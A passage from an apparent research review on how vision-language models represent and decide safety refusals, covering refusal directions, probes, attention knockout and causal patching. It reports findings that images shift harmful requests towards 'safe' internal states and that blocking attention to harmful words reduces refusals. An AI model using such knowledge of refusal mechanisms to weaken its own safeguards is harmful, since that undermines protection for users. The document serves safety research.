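Researchers apply the same standard formula to different examples. D'Incà, Sebe and Mancini (2026), in *Harnessing Textual Refusal Directions for Multimodal Safety*, use only the harmful written requests that the model refused and the harmless ones it answered. *Visual Grounding Safety in Vision-Language Models* (2026) uses a scale from 0 to 1 like the one above, but its end points are the averages for all harmless and all harmful requests, whether or not the model refused them. In two models, extra training moved harmful requests towards the harmful end of this scale, while harmless ones stayed near the other end.

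Other directions concern abstention. *When Visual Evidence Is Insufficient* (Suresh, Dayal and colleagues, 2026) uses harmless questions that cannot be answered from the picture. It compares those the model declined with those it tried to answer, balancing the two groups by question type. *When Safety Overrides Vision* (2026) also compares abstentions with answers, but reads the hidden state at the first generated token instead of the last input token. If the model has already chosen its first word by then, the direction may partly reflect that word. All of these directions are called "refusal directions" or something similar, but they may not point the same way.

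Any two groups of examples have slightly different averages, so subtracting one average from the other always produces some direction. Suresh and colleagues therefore compute a second direction after shuffling the "refused" and "answered" labels within each type of question. They can then check whether shifting hidden states along the real direction has a larger effect than shifting them along the shuffled one.

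### Linear probes on attention heads

A linear probe is a small classifier that researchers train on a model's internal vectors while leaving the model unchanged. Zheng, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Spot Risks Before Speaking! Unraveling Safety Attention Heads in Large Vision-Language Models*, trained one for every attention head in the language model:

$$g(a) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-\theta \cdot a}}$$

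Here $a$ is the head's output at the final position, just before the model generates its first word, and $\theta$ is a list of weights, trained so that $g(a)$ is close to one for harmful inputs and close to zero for harmless ones. Training can set the probe's weights to whatever values best separate the two groups, whereas a refusal direction depends only on the groups' averages.

Zheng and colleagues combined harmless examples with harmful ones from MM-SafetyBench, which has 5,040 harmful examples across 13 subjects. With a tenth of the data for training, more than half of the heads classified over 80% of the remaining inputs correctly. They then cut the training data to 0.1% to find the heads with the clearest signal. A small group, which they call safety heads, still consistently exceeded 80% accuracy over 20 random draws of the training examples.

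A single classifier that combined their outputs reached 95.4% accuracy on MM-SafetyBench and 98.4% on VLGuard, another safety test set, when the researchers trained it on each set separately. A classifier trained on MM-SafetyBench alone still reached 88.6% on VLGuard. Averaging over all the input tokens instead of using the last one reduced accuracy on MM-SafetyBench to 67.1%.

### What a successful probe shows

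Most of the 95.4% accuracy in the same study could come from differences between two collections of pictures, because only the images distinguish harmful inputs from harmless ones in this version of MM-SafetyBench. Zheng and colleagues also trained classifiers on LLaVA's vision encoder alone, which has no access to the question and takes no part in choosing words, and these reached 92.6% to 94.0%. On VLGuard, where the harm can also lie in the words, the encoder classifiers did no better than chance, at 50%. The 98.4% accuracy on VLGuard must therefore depend on something the language model adds, though this could be the wording of the questions rather than a judgement about harm.

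The model's behaviour is another reason for caution. LLaVA-1.5-7B complied with 87.2% of the harmful requests in the MM-SafetyBench test and answered 94.9% of the harmless ones. Used as a classifier of harm, its refusals would be right 53.9% of the time. A probe that is right 95.4% of the time can't be detecting the model's decision to refuse, because the model didn't decide to refuse in most of the harmful cases. The probe may be detecting the model's recognition of harm, or just the kind of picture.

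A successful probe shows that the information is present in the vector, but not that later layers use it. For example, a probe could probably learn from the same states whether a photograph was taken outdoors, even if that had no effect on refusal. Karamat, Hassan and Chamon (2026), in *Depth-Dependent Safety Geometry in Vision-Language Models*, found a case of this in Qwen3-VL-4B. Safe and unsafe inputs separate clearly in the later layers of the vision encoder, but shifting the states along the direction that separates them hardly affects refusal.

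The labels are part of the problem. If researchers label examples by content, as Zheng and colleagues did, the probe can succeed by detecting weapons or violent words. Li and colleagues instead labeled examples by what the model did. They used harmful requests it refused as positive examples and harmless requests it answered as negative examples, and discarded the rest. This is safer because harmful requests that the model answered no longer count as examples of refusal.

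That design doesn't remove the confound entirely, because every positive example is still harmful and every negative one harmless, so a probe could succeed by detecting weapons. A stricter comparison would keep the content similar and vary only the outcome, for example by pairing harmful requests that the model refused with equally harmful ones on the same subjects that it answered. The matched abstention examples of Suresh and colleagues come closer, since all of their questions are harmless and unanswerable. Such examples are harder to collect for safety refusals, because well-trained models answer few plainly harmful requests.

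Li and colleagues therefore used probes only to shortlist neurons. From about a million neurons per model, they kept between 1,800 and 2,300 whose activity predicted the outcome. They then altered neurons from the top of the list one at a time, which gave causal evidence that between 48 and 130 per model affect the refusal of written requests. They didn't test every candidate, so these counts don't give the probes' error rate.

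### How an image shifts the hidden states

These measurements can help test the competing explanations for why an image made LLaVA answer more harmful requests. Liu and colleagues compared five versions of each request, with the original image, a blank image, a noisy image, a written caption, or no image at all. They plotted the hidden states at the final position after the last layer along the two directions in which the states varied most. In LLaVA-1.5 and a related model, the three versions with an image formed groups clearly apart from the two without one. Unsafe replies followed the same division. They were common with any of the images, but LLaVA-1.5-7B gave them to only 5.5% of requests when a caption replaced the image.

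Liu and colleagues describe the state with an image as an ideal state plus an unwanted shift:

$$h(x, \text{img}) = h^{*}(x, \text{img}) + \alpha\,\bigl(h(x, \text{img}') - h(x)\bigr)$$

Here $x$ is the text, $\text{img}'$ is a meaningless image, and $\alpha$, between 0 and 1, sets the size of the shift. The ideal state $h^{*}$ would contain what the picture shows without the side effects of having a picture. The method assumes $h^{*}$, since no run of the model produces it.

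A plot of the largest differences doesn't show whether those differences matter for refusal. In the two-number example, an image that shifts the bicycle question by (−4, 3), a length of 5, leaves its position at 0.4 because the shift is at right angles to the refusal direction. A shift of (−1.2, −1.6) has a length of only 2 but moves the question from 0.4 to 0, the position of the average answered input.

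Zou and colleagues measured the part of the shift that lies along the direction between harmful and harmless text. They gave LLaVA-1.5-7B and MiniGPT-4-7B each request once with a picture and once with a caption in its place. In the middle layers, a probe trained on captioned requests correctly classified about 90% of other captioned requests as safe or unsafe, but only about 60% of requests with pictures. It labelled about 95% of the safe requests with pictures as safe, but also mislabelled about 70% of the unsafe ones as safe.

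The researchers then compared the direction in which adding an image shifts the model's internal states with the direction from unsafe to safe text. The cosine similarity, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means a right angle, was above 0.7 for harmful requests that the model answered and below 0.2 for those it refused. Blank images also moved the states towards the safe side. These results fit the view that an image makes the model represent a harmful request as safe, but they are a correlation between averages for a few groups of requests. The safe direction also comes from content labels, so it may reflect the subject of a request as well as its perceived risk.

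The two probe studies disagree about LLaVA-1.5-7B. Zou and colleagues' probe reached only about 65% even when trained on requests with pictures, and they concluded that the model struggles to tell safe from unsafe when there is an image. Zheng and colleagues reached 95.4% on the same model. They used selected attention heads instead of the whole hidden state, which may explain some of the gap. The test data probably explain more, since the vision encoder alone reached 94.0% on Zheng and colleagues' data. Neither number measures the model's general ability to recognize harm in pictures.

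Zheng and colleagues also found fewer safety heads when LLaVA received images than when it received only text. After safety training on images, LLaVA's rejection rate rose from 41.9% to 81.3%, and the number of safety heads also rose. These results are consistent with the idea that images weaken the signal, but the count relies on probes and shares their weakness.

In newer models, the shift can go the other way. D'Incà and colleagues took refusal directions from text and projected pictures onto them. In Gemma 3 4B, safe and unsafe pictures both landed well towards refusal, with little separation between them. The separation was only slightly better in Qwen3-VL-8B and InternVL3.5-8B. They then averaged the hidden states for plain images in random colours and subtracted this average from every state. After this correction, unsafe pictures lay nearer the refused text and safe ones nearer the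 answered text, and the separation improved across layers in all three models.

The effect of having any image at all had been hiding a real difference between the pictures. A raw projection from an input with an image can't be compared with one from text alone, because the image may move the zero point. The opposite results from LLaVA and Gemma suggest that the zero point moves in different directions in different models. That could help explain why a blank image raises refusal in some models and lowers it in others. But the experiments differed in more than their models, since D'Incà and colleagues asked for captions of pictures while Zou and colleagues used harmful requests.

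### Certainty and calibration

A refusal score is calibrated if it matches how often the model refuses. Among all requests with a score of 0.8, for example, the model should refuse 80%:

$$P(\text{refusal} \mid S = s) = s$$

The first-token score in the bicycle example fails this test, since it was 0.62 when the probability of refusal was 0.56. Even the 0.56 is correct only if the model samples its first token from its predicted probabilities. In many experiments, the model always picks the most likely token instead. It would then start with "Sorry" every time, and the refusal rate for this request would be close to 100%.

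Projections must be converted into probabilities, because a position of 0.4 on the refusal direction is only a distance. Probes produce numbers between zero and one, but high accuracy doesn't make those numbers calibrated. A probe that gave 0.6 to every harmful request and 0.4 to every harmless one would classify all of them correctly, but its scores would be wrong as probabilities.

Jain, Shrivastava and colleagues (2024) made an early attempt at a usable score in *Refusal Tokens*. In the training data for Llama 3 8B, a text-only model, they added one special token to the start of every refusal and a different one to the start of every answer. The trained model produces one of these tokens before anything else, so the probability of the refusal token serves as a score. This avoids the ambiguity of "I", because the token has only one use. An operator can set a threshold and have the model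 refuse whenever the score exceeds it.

Jain and colleagues acknowledge that the probability may not be perfectly calibrated, so they tried a range of thresholds. Their test set had 1,000 requests that the model should refuse and 379 similar ones that it should answer. Lowering the threshold made the model refuse more requests of both kinds. When the training data included harmless requests that resembled refusable ones, the model with the token handled this trade-off better than a model trained without it. They also trained a version with five refusal tokens, one for each type of reason, which can distinguish a safety refusal from an abstention. The method can't measure certainty in an existing model because adding the tokens requires retraining it.

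A calibrated score would still not show whether the refusals are right. Suresh and colleagues tested models on questions that their pictures can't answer, so the ideal refusal rate was 100%. InternVL3-8B refused 26.6% of them. With the same pictures and questions, it refused 65.5% when an instruction before the question told it to refuse if the image gave too little evidence, and 57.5% when an instruction told it to refuse anything that "should not be answered", with no mention of evidence. A score that followed these changes perfectly would measure the model's readiness to refuse, which an instruction can raise even if the model hasn't detected that anything is missing from the picture.

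## Cutting attention between image and text

A probe can find signs of refusal in a hidden state without showing that later layers use them. To test whether they do, researchers can cut attention links, the only route between positions in a standard transformer, to stop information from reaching a position and see what the model can no longer do. They have mostly applied this method to models that describe pictures or answer questions about them, and their results differ on the route that visual information takes.

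### What attention weights leave out

Attention weights alone don't show which image tokens affect the reply, although reading them is simpler than cutting attention. The final position may give a large weight to the image tokens covering the bicycle lock. But a head multiplies each weight by a value vector, so if the vectors for those tokens are near zero, the head adds almost nothing from them to the final position. Later layers may also not use what the head adds.

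Attention weights can be misleading about which layers matter most. Kaduri and colleagues measured how InternVL2-76B, a large open model, divides its attention while describing a photograph. Image tokens get a large share in the first few layers, then much less, with a moderate rise in layers 20 to 40. But when the researchers blocked all access to the image outside layers 20 to 40, including in the first few layers, the descriptions stayed close to the originals.

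Kim, Kang and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Attention Heads for Image-to-Text Information Flow in Large Vision-Language Models*, found no significant correlation between the attention weight a head gives to the image and how much the answer depends on that head. For individual image tokens, weight and causal importance were more closely related, with a correlation of 0.70 in LLaVA-1.5-7B, but the model did not need many of the high-weight tokens. Some of those are probably attention sinks, which receive high weight but carry little information.

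Liu, Choi and colleagues (2026) report evidence more favourable to attention weights in *Aligning What Vision-Language Models See and Perceive with Adaptive Information Flow*. They ranked LLaVA-1.5-7B's image tokens by the attention they received from the text, then hid some of them from the text. Accuracy stayed stable when they hid the lowest-ranked 90%, but hiding the top 10% more than halved it on TextVQA, a test of reading words in photographs. They found that the variation in a token's weight across layers was a better guide than the weight itself. In Qwen2.5-VL-7B, the top fifth of tokens by weight included 28.8% of those covering small objects, while the fifth whose weight was most concentrated in a few layers included 49.7%. Weights are therefore useful for shortlisting image tokens, but showing that the model depends on a link between image and text requires an intervention.

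### How attention knockout works

Attention knockout blocks chosen positions from attending to chosen others. It extends the causal mask, which already adds minus infinity to the score of every later position:

$$M'_{s,t} = \begin{cases} -\infty & \text{if } t > s, \text{ or if } s \in R \text{ and } t \in S \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

Here $R$ is the set of positions that would receive information and $S$ is the set that would supply it. To block the direct pathway, a researcher puts the final position in $R$ and the image tokens in $S$. The researcher can cut the text-mediated pathway at either of its two links, by stopping the query tokens from attending to the image tokens or by stopping the final position from attending to the query tokens.

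Suppose that the final position attends to three tokens with weights of 0.2, 0.3 and 0.5, and a researcher cuts the link to the first. Scores of $\ln 0.2$, $\ln 0.3$ and $\ln 0.5$ would produce these weights in the softmax, because their exponentials are 0.2, 0.3 and 0.5, which add up to one. Adding minus infinity to the first score makes its exponential zero, and the sum falls to 0.8:

$$\frac{0}{0.8} = 0, \qquad \frac{0.3}{0.8} = 0.375, \qquad \frac{0.5}{0.8} = 0.625$$

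The new weights add up to one, so each remaining token counts for 25% more than before. If the three tokens have values of 10, 2 and 4, the head's output before the cut is 0.2 × 10 + 0.3 × 2 + 0.5 × 4 = 4.6. After the cut, it is 0.375 × 2 + 0.625 × 4 = 3.25. Subtracting the first token's contribution without rescaling the other weights would give 2.6.

Knocking out a token also amplifies the others. Cutting links with a combined weight of $w$ multiplies the remaining weights by $1/(1-w)$. That is a small change when $w$ is 0.2, but a tenfold one when the image tokens hold 90% of a head's attention. Some of the damage may therefore come from this distortion instead of the missing information. Kim and colleagues also object that removing the image tokens' contribution puts the model in a state it would not normally be in. They replace the image tokens' keys and values with averages, so that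 the head still receives something typical of an image.

The effect also depends on which layers and heads the cut covers. *What Keeps Vision-Language Models Looking at the Image?* (2026) blocks access to the image in every head and can start the cut partway through a written answer. It keeps all the states the model computed before the cut, so any image information that has already reached the text stays there. Cutting a single layer may do little if neighbouring layers can move the same information, while cutting every layer can't show where the transfer happens. Many studies compromise by moving a window of several layers through the model.

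### Two transfers from image to question

In *Cross-modal Information Flow in Multimodal Large Language Models*, Zhang and colleagues moved a nine-layer window through four LLaVA models. They used about 5,500 questions of six types from GQA, a collection of questions about photographs. Three types offered a choice between two attributes, categories or positions, such as "wood or metal?" The others asked what two objects had in common, whether certain objects were present, or for an attribute such as where in the picture the dog was. The researchers kept only questions that the model answered correctly, and measured the relative change in the probability of its original answer:

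$$\text{change} = \frac{p_2 - p_1}{p_1} \times 100\%$$

If a word's probability falls from 0.80 to 0.32, the change is −60%, though the word may still be the most probable one. The table gives the results for LLaVA-1.5-13B, which has 40 layers.

| Blocked link | Where it matters | Change in the answer's probability |
|---|---|---|
| Image to question | Layers 0 to 4 | About −60% on average |
| Image to question | Around layer 10 | About −21% on average for four types, less for the other two |
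| Question to final position | Middle layers | Up to about −30% for choices between attributes |
| Image to final position | Nowhere clearly | Little, except a slight fall for open questions about attributes |
| Final position to itself | Nowhere | Negligible |

The two drops for the image-to-question link have different sources. Zhang and colleagues divided the image tokens into those covering the relevant objects and the rest. Blocking the object tokens caused most of the later drop, and blocking the other tokens caused most of the early one. They concluded that the question tokens first receive information about the whole scene, then about the relevant objects, and that the result passes from them to the final position. The other three models showed a similar sequence. The layer numbers are approximate, because a window centred on layer 10 covers layers 6 to 14.

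They also projected the final position's hidden states onto the vocabulary. The answer appeared in lower case in the middle layers, with a probability of roughly 20% to 70% depending on the question type, and later layers capitalized it. The model evidently determined the answer well before the exact token. If refusals develop in the same way, changing the probability of "Sorry" in a late layer may affect only the wording.

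The choice of questions may favour the text-mediated pathway. In three of the six types, the question contains the correct answer, so the model can find the word among the question tokens once it has identified the right option. The only type with a visible direct effect doesn't offer options.

### Descriptions written without access to the image

Kaduri and colleagues asked InternVL2-76B to "describe the image" for about 80 photographs. They compared the objects in each new description with those in the model's original one, using GPT-4 to match the lists. Precision is the share of objects in the new description that were also in the original, recall is the share of original objects that survived, and the F1 score combines them:

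$$F_1 = \frac{2 \times \text{precision} \times \text{recall}}{\text{precision} + \text{recall}}$$

The original description of one photograph mentioned a pigeon, a bagel and a plastic spoon, while the new description mentioned only the pigeon. Precision was 1 and recall was 1/3, so the F1 score was 0.5. The practical maximum is about 0.8, because GPT-4 doesn't always match objects consistently, even when the cut barely affects the description.

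When the researchers blocked the generated tokens from attending to the image in every layer, the average score was 0.4. The model still described a black cat in a white sink, information that must have come through the query tokens, but it left out the tap and the toothpaste. When they instead blocked only the query tokens, the score was zero. A third cut blocked both groups. When they applied each of the three cuts everywhere except layers 20 to 40, the scores were 0.75 to 0.81, so a quarter of the layers can carry most of the image information the descriptions need.

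The zero is surprising because the generated tokens could still attend to the image directly. One reason may be that Kaduri and colleagues count every input token after the image as a query token, including the final one, so the model had to choose its first word without any visual information. A bad first word could then have made the rest of the description worse. But that can't be the whole explanation, since LLaVA-1.5-7B began normally under the same cut, with "The image features a", and still described a person in a tie where the photograph showed pigeons, even though it could read the image directly after the first word.

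In a further test, the researchers kept only the internal states of the query "describe the image" and used them to answer yes-or-no questions about the same picture. Average accuracy was 61.0%, compared with 84.8% when the model received the full picture with each question. Adding the 5% of image tokens with the most attention raised it to 81.5%. The query tokens seem to hold the gist of a picture, and the model gets the details from the image tokens.

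### Reading objects from the image tokens

Neo, Ong and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Interpreting Visual Information Processing in Vision-Language Models*, argued for the direct pathway. They first checked where LLaVA-1.5 stores information about an object by replacing image tokens with an average token. On 100 questions such as "What is on the bed?", replacing the tokens over the object and those next to them, about 33 tokens, made the model lose 86.7% of the answers it had got right, while replacing 40 random tokens lost none. *Mechanisms of Object Localization in Vision-Language Models* (2026) ran a similar test on three models and again found that the essential information lies within the object. The effect was greater on locating objects than on naming them.

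Neo and colleagues then left the object's tokens intact and blocked attention to them from the final position only. Blocking layers 15 to 24 reduced accuracy to 82% of its original level, and blocking all layers reduced it to 67%. Blocking the first ten layers had no effect. They concluded that the model extracts information about objects directly from the image tokens in the middle and later layers.

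Comparing the two experiments supports the weaker conclusion that the information needed for most answers has another route available. The model loses almost nine in ten answers without the object's tokens, but only one in three without the direct link to them. The information could travel through the question, other image tokens, or the formatting markers that follow the question.

### Attention heads and selected image tokens

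Kim and colleagues looked for the individual heads that carry this information, asking ten models to name the main object in a picture. Cutting one head at a time revealed little. In LLaVA-1.5-7B, no head accounted for more than 5% of the effect on the answer's raw score in 80% of cases. They therefore cut many random groups of heads and fitted a linear model to the results:

$$\hat{\pi}(x) = x^{\top}\theta + b$$

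Here $x$ has a 1 for every intact head and a 0 for every ablated one, $\theta$ holds each head's estimated contribution, and $b$ is a constant. The score $\hat{\pi}$ is scaled so that 0 means no head can read the image and 1 means all of them can. In every model, the formula explained at least 77% of the variation in the scores on average.

Restoring the score to 0.8 took far fewer heads than lowering it to 0.2, and the difference was greater in larger models. A small group of heads can restore most of the score, but when a researcher removes that group, other heads compensate. If refusal is spread across heads in this way, a search for "the refusal head" could fail because cutting any single head could appear to have little effect.

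They also tested which text tokens received the image information. In LLaVA-1.5-7B, it went to the final position and to the pieces of the word "ASSISTANT", which marks the start of the model's turn. Letting only three of these tokens attend to the image preserved 97.7% of the score. The words of the question received no significant amount of image information. The researchers infer that the question's meaning reaches these last tokens first and then influences which image information they receive. But they ran this test with only the most important attention heads active, so it could have missed image information that reaches the question through other heads.

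Liu, Choi and colleagues hid selected image tokens from all the text tokens. Other image tokens could still attend to the hidden ones, so neighbouring tokens could retain some of their information. Hiding image tokens with irregular attention patterns raised accuracy on RealWorldQA, a set of questions about everyday scenes, from 55.6% to 60.5% in LLaVA-1.5-7B and from 68.5% to 74.5% in Qwen2.5-VL-7B. Hiding an equal share of random image tokens left LLaVA at 55.7%, so the gain depends on which tokens are hidden.

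### Whether the question always mediates

Zhang and colleagues found that visual information reaches the final position through the question, while Neo and colleagues found that it comes directly from the image. Kaduri and colleagues found both routes, with the gist coming through the query tokens and the details directly from the image. Kim and colleagues found that the question's words receive hardly any visual information.

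Some of this disagreement comes from how the studies group the tokens. The "ASSISTANT" marker comes after the question but before the final position. Kaduri and colleagues count such markers as query tokens, so blocking the query tokens also closes any route through the marker. Neo and colleagues blocked only the final position, and Kim and colleagues point out that this could not stop the flow completely because it left that route open. The studies also use different measures. Zhang and colleagues measure changes in the answer's probability, so a fall from 0.99 to 0.60 counts as a clear effect, but it would not change accuracy.

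*Pathways of Visual Information Flow in Vision-Language Models* (Salazar, Frank and colleagues, 2026) applied the same cuts to three tasks in Qwen3-VL-4B: naming an object (recognition), saying where one object was relative to another (relations), and saying where an object was in the picture (localization). The table shows how blocking each link in all layers changed accuracy, in percentage points.

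| Task | Image to final position | Image to query tokens | Query tokens to final position |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recognition, drawn shapes | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Relations, drawn shapes | 0.0 | −10.5 | 0.0 |
| Localization, drawn shapes | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Recognition, photographs | +1.4 | −2.7 | +2.1 |
| Relations, photographs | −1.5 | −34.9 | −1.5 |
| Localization, photographs | +3.6 | −18.3 | −1.6 |

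None of the tasks needs the direct pathway, though the model may still use it. Relations depend heavily on attention from the query tokens to the image. Salazar and colleagues swapped hidden states between runs and found that the route the model normally uses depends on the task.

### What a loss, a zero or a gain permits

The 34.9-point loss on relations shows that, for these photographs and questions, the model's other routes can't fully replace the link from the image to the query tokens. The loss doesn't show whether the link carries the objects' positions or just their identities, which the model would also need to answer the question. A large loss could also come from general damage caused by the intervention, so a comparison with random cuts, like those of Liu, Choi and colleagues, is valuable.

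A cut that has no effect supports a much weaker conclusion than one that does. With drawn shapes, Qwen3-VL-4B recognized every object whichever of the three links the researchers cut. Its accuracy without the image was 24.5%, so visual information must still have reached it by some route. The result shows only that the model can manage without the cut link while its other routes are intact. The small effect of blocking the final position from attending to the query tokens is ambiguous for the same reason. Salazar and colleagues suggest that the information may have travelled through formatting markers, which they didn't block, or that the model may have switched to the direct pathway.

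An improved score might be noise. The recognition test with photographs had only 146 examples, so a gain of 1.4 points is two extra correct answers. The 3.6-point gain on localization is harder to dismiss, because that test had 3,407 examples and the gain is equivalent to about 120 of them. If a gain is real, the link was making some answers worse in normal runs, which an unchanged score couldn't establish. The same link may still help with other questions. Part of the gain could also come from renormalization, which gives more weight to the remaining tokens.

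### Refusal under knockout

All of these results concern visual question answering and description. We found no study that measures safety refusal while cutting attention between image and text. Xu and colleagues reduced refusals by blocking attention to harmful words, but the harmful content in those inputs was in the text.

The closest result with images came by accident from an experiment by Kaduri and colleagues. When they blocked the query tokens from attending to the image, InternVL2-76B responded to harmless photographs with apologies. It wrote that it had no access to visual content, kept repeating "I'm sorry", or said "I'm sorry, I can't help you with that request" and added that it couldn't describe images. These are abstentions, but a first-token refusal score or a search for stock phrases would count them as refusals. If the same cut made a model refuse more requests about weapons,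 that might be only because it could no longer see the picture.

A fall in refusals would be just as ambiguous. If the query tokens can't attend to a photograph of a bicycle lock, "How do I get this off without the key?" might be about a ring or a suitcase. A model that then gave general advice would have lost the information that made the request suspicious, but it could still be able to refuse. A researcher could check by asking the model, under the same cut, to name the object in the picture. If it still recognized the lock but no longer refused, the cut would have removed something more specific to refusal. Even then, the result would show only which link carries the necessary information, because the decision could form later, in feed-forward units that the cut doesn't touch.

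## Swapping internal states between matched inputs

Cutting an attention link shows whether a model needs it, but a model may use a link in every normal run and still give the same answer when the link is removed. Causal patching is a way to look for what the model uses. A researcher runs the model on two inputs with different answers, copies hidden states from one run into the other, and checks whether the answer changes accordingly. Salazar and colleagues used this method to work out why earlier studies had disagreed about how visual information reaches the answer. Researchers could use the same design to test refusal, but the closest experiment so far concerns safety judgements.

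### How causal patching works

Suppose, for example, that a vision-language model receives two drawings that are identical except that one shows a circle and the other a star. It must answer the same question about both: "What is the shape of the object in the image?" The circle is the original input, and the star is the counterfactual input.

1. Run the model on the star and save the hidden states after every layer.
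2. Run the model on the circle and stop after a chosen layer $\ell$.
3. Replace the hidden states of one group of tokens with the saved states from the same positions.
4. Let the remaining layers run as usual and measure the probability of "star".

Salazar and colleagues patched the image tokens, the query tokens and the final position separately. Both inputs contain the same words, so any difference between their states at the query tokens must come from the image. Copying the query-token states therefore transfers only the visual information that has already reached those tokens.

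The restoration score measures how far the copied states move the model towards the counterfactual answer, which is "star" in this example:

$$\text{restoration} = \frac{p_{\text{patched}} - p_{\text{original}}}{p_{\text{counterfactual}} - p_{\text{original}}}$$

All three terms are probabilities of "star": $p_{\text{original}}$ in the untouched circle run, $p_{\text{counterfactual}}$ in the star run, and $p_{\text{patched}}$ in the circle run with the copied states.

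Suppose "star" has a probability of 0.05 when the model sees the circle, 0.85 when it sees the star, and 0.65 when it sees the circle but has some states from the star run. The score is

$$\frac{0.65 - 0.05}{0.85 - 0.05} = \frac{0.60}{0.80} = 0.75$$

so the copied states closed three quarters of the gap. Salazar and colleagues used only pairs in which the model answered both inputs correctly, and they set scores below 0 or above 1 to the nearest limit.

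Some high scores follow from the model's design. After the last layer, the final position alone determines the next word, so patching it there always gives a score of 1. At the input, all the visual information is in the image tokens, so patching them must also score highly (apart from the extra image features that Qwen3-VL adds in its first three layers). A successful image patch in a later layer doesn't identify the route the information takes, because the new information may still reach the query tokens afterwards.

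Patching in the layers in between should give different results for the two pathways. If the model uses the direct pathway, patching the image tokens should work until the final position has the information, and patching the query tokens should never work. If it uses the text-mediated pathway, patching the query tokens should work in some middle layers where patching the image tokens no longer does.

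### The route depends on the task

Salazar and colleagues used the same three tasks as in their knockout experiments: recognition, relations and localization. They could change one feature of a drawing at a time. For left-right questions about photographs, they mirrored the image. For recognition, they paired photographs of different objects and used the same question for both, such as "What is the person holding?"

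They first copied the query tokens' states in every layer and left the image tokens unchanged. The query tokens then carried information about one picture and the image tokens about the other, so the answer showed which set of tokens determined it. The table gives the percentage of answers that matched the query tokens in three sizes of Qwen3-VL. The rest matched the image tokens.

| Task | 4B | 8B | 32B |
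|---|---|---|---|
| Recognition, drawn shapes | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Relations, drawn shapes | 98.0 | 79.5 | 100.0 |
| Localization, drawn shapes | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Recognition, photographs | 3.3 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Relations, photographs | 91.4 | 98.7 | 99.1 |
| Localization, photographs | 89.9 | 85.1 | 94.1 |

Recognition used the direct pathway, relations used the text-mediated one, and localization switched between them depending on the image. In the 4B model, every localization answer about a drawn shape matched the image tokens, while 89.9% of those about photographs matched the query tokens. Salazar and colleagues suggest that the model may have to find the right object among the others in a photograph before it can give its location.

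Patching one layer at a time in the 4B model showed the same pattern. In recognition, patching the query tokens had no effect in any layer. In relations, the information moved from the image tokens to the query tokens in the middle layers, and then to the final position. Patching three neighbouring layers together did not change these routes.

The dominant route also depends on the answer format. These experiments asked for a single word without listing options. When the prompt listed the permitted answers, patching the query tokens in the middle layers often changed the answer on recognition tasks, so recognition had moved towards text mediation. Accuracy on the drawn shapes was 100% with either format, so the task hadn't become harder. Rewording the question without adding options left the dominant route unchanged.

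These results explain much of the disagreement between the knockout studies. Neo and colleagues, who argued for the direct pathway, asked the model to name objects. The LLaVA study by Zhang, Yadav and colleagues, which found that the question carries the visual information, used three types of question that offered a choice between two answers.

InternVL3.5-4B and LLaVA-1.5-7B followed the same pattern as Qwen3-VL-4B, except that LLaVA also used the text-mediated pathway to locate drawn shapes. *Arbitration Failure, Not Perceptual Blindness* (2026) separately supports the direct pathway. It tested nine models with questions about colour, pairing ordinary pictures, such as a yellow banana, with altered ones, such as a blue banana. Patching only the text tokens changed 0 to 2% of answers. Patching only the image tokens had nearly the same effect as patching the whole sequence in the LLaVA family.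 In Qwen2-VL, it had 70% of the whole-sequence effect, which suggests that some of the information had already moved to the text.

### Why cutting a route can have no effect

Patching shows that Qwen3-VL-4B recognizes objects directly from the image tokens. Yet when Salazar and colleagues cut this direct pathway, the model's recognition didn't suffer. They conclude that the model fell back on the text-mediated pathway. Text-only models also have backups, but those usually make up for only part of a loss.

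This explanation requires the query tokens to contain enough visual information to answer the question. Salazar and colleagues tested this by giving the model an image of random noise, so that the image tokens held nothing useful, and copying in the query tokens' states, in every layer, from a run with the real picture. The table shows the results for questions the model had answered correctly with the real picture.

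| Task | Correct answers with noise image (%) | Restoration score |
|---|---|---|
| Recognition, drawn shapes | 100.0 | 1.00 |
| Relations, drawn shapes | 100.0 | 1.00 |
| Localization, drawn shapes | 100.0 | 0.08 |
| Recognition, photographs | 81.9 | 0.82 |
| Relations, photographs | 94.9 | 1.00 |
| Localization, photographs | 95.8 | 1.00 |

The query tokens are therefore enough to produce most answers, even in recognition, where the model normally does not use them. Recognition of objects in photographs rose to 91.7% when a plain black or white image was used instead of noise.

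The restoration score was low (0.08) because it is measured differently from accuracy. Accuracy compared only the four permitted answers (top, bottom, left and right), and the correct one always ranked highest. The restoration score uses probabilities over the whole vocabulary, where the model's most likely word was "center" in 399 of 400 cases. The probability of the expected word therefore hardly reflected the information that was present.

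For recognition, the three tests seem to contradict one another because they measure different things. Patching between two real pictures shows which source determines the answer when the sources conflict, and it points to the direct pathway. The knockout tests whether that pathway is necessary, and cutting it does no harm. With the noise image, there is no conflicting source, and the query tokens can supply the answer by themselves.

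The evidence about normal use is still indirect, because the image tokens and query tokens always correspond to the same picture in an ordinary run. A model that combined both but gave more weight to the image tokens would follow them in almost every conflict. The layer-by-layer results make this explanation less likely, since patching the query tokens in such a model should have changed the probabilities at least slightly.

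The role of the formatting markers between the question and the final position is also uncertain, because Salazar and colleagues neither patched them nor cut their links. Kim and colleagues found that LLaVA's "ASSISTANT" marker receives visual information, so some information that seems to take the direct pathway may pass through markers. If so, recognition would survive a cut between the image and the final position even without any fallback.

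In LLaVA-1.5-7B, cutting the link from the image to the final position lowered recognition of drawn shapes by only half a point. Cutting the link from the image to the query tokens lowered it from 100% to 24.5%, the same as with no image. These results are also hard to reconcile with a direct pathway for recognition in this model, unless the second cut did more general damage.

### A matched-pair test for refusal

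If knocking out a link leaves the refusal rate unchanged, the link may still be part of the route the model normally uses to refuse. Testing whether it is requires two pictures that differ only in whether they make the request harmful.

Suppose two photographs show the same locked bicycle. In one, a shop's price tag hangs from the handlebars, and in the other, a plain ribbon of the same size and colour. With each photograph, the user asks "How do I get this off without the key?" The price tag suggests that the user is trying to steal the bicycle from a shop. If the model refuses with the price tag and answers with the ribbon, the researcher can use the pair.

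The outcome is the first-token refusal score, $S$. When the researcher copies states from the harmful run into the harmless one, the restoration score becomes

$$\text{restoration} = \frac{S_{\text{patched}} - S_{\text{harmless}}}{S_{\text{harmful}} - S_{\text{harmless}}}$$

The researcher would calculate this score at every layer for the image tokens, the query tokens, the formatting markers and the final position. A high score means the copied states are enough to push the model towards refusing.

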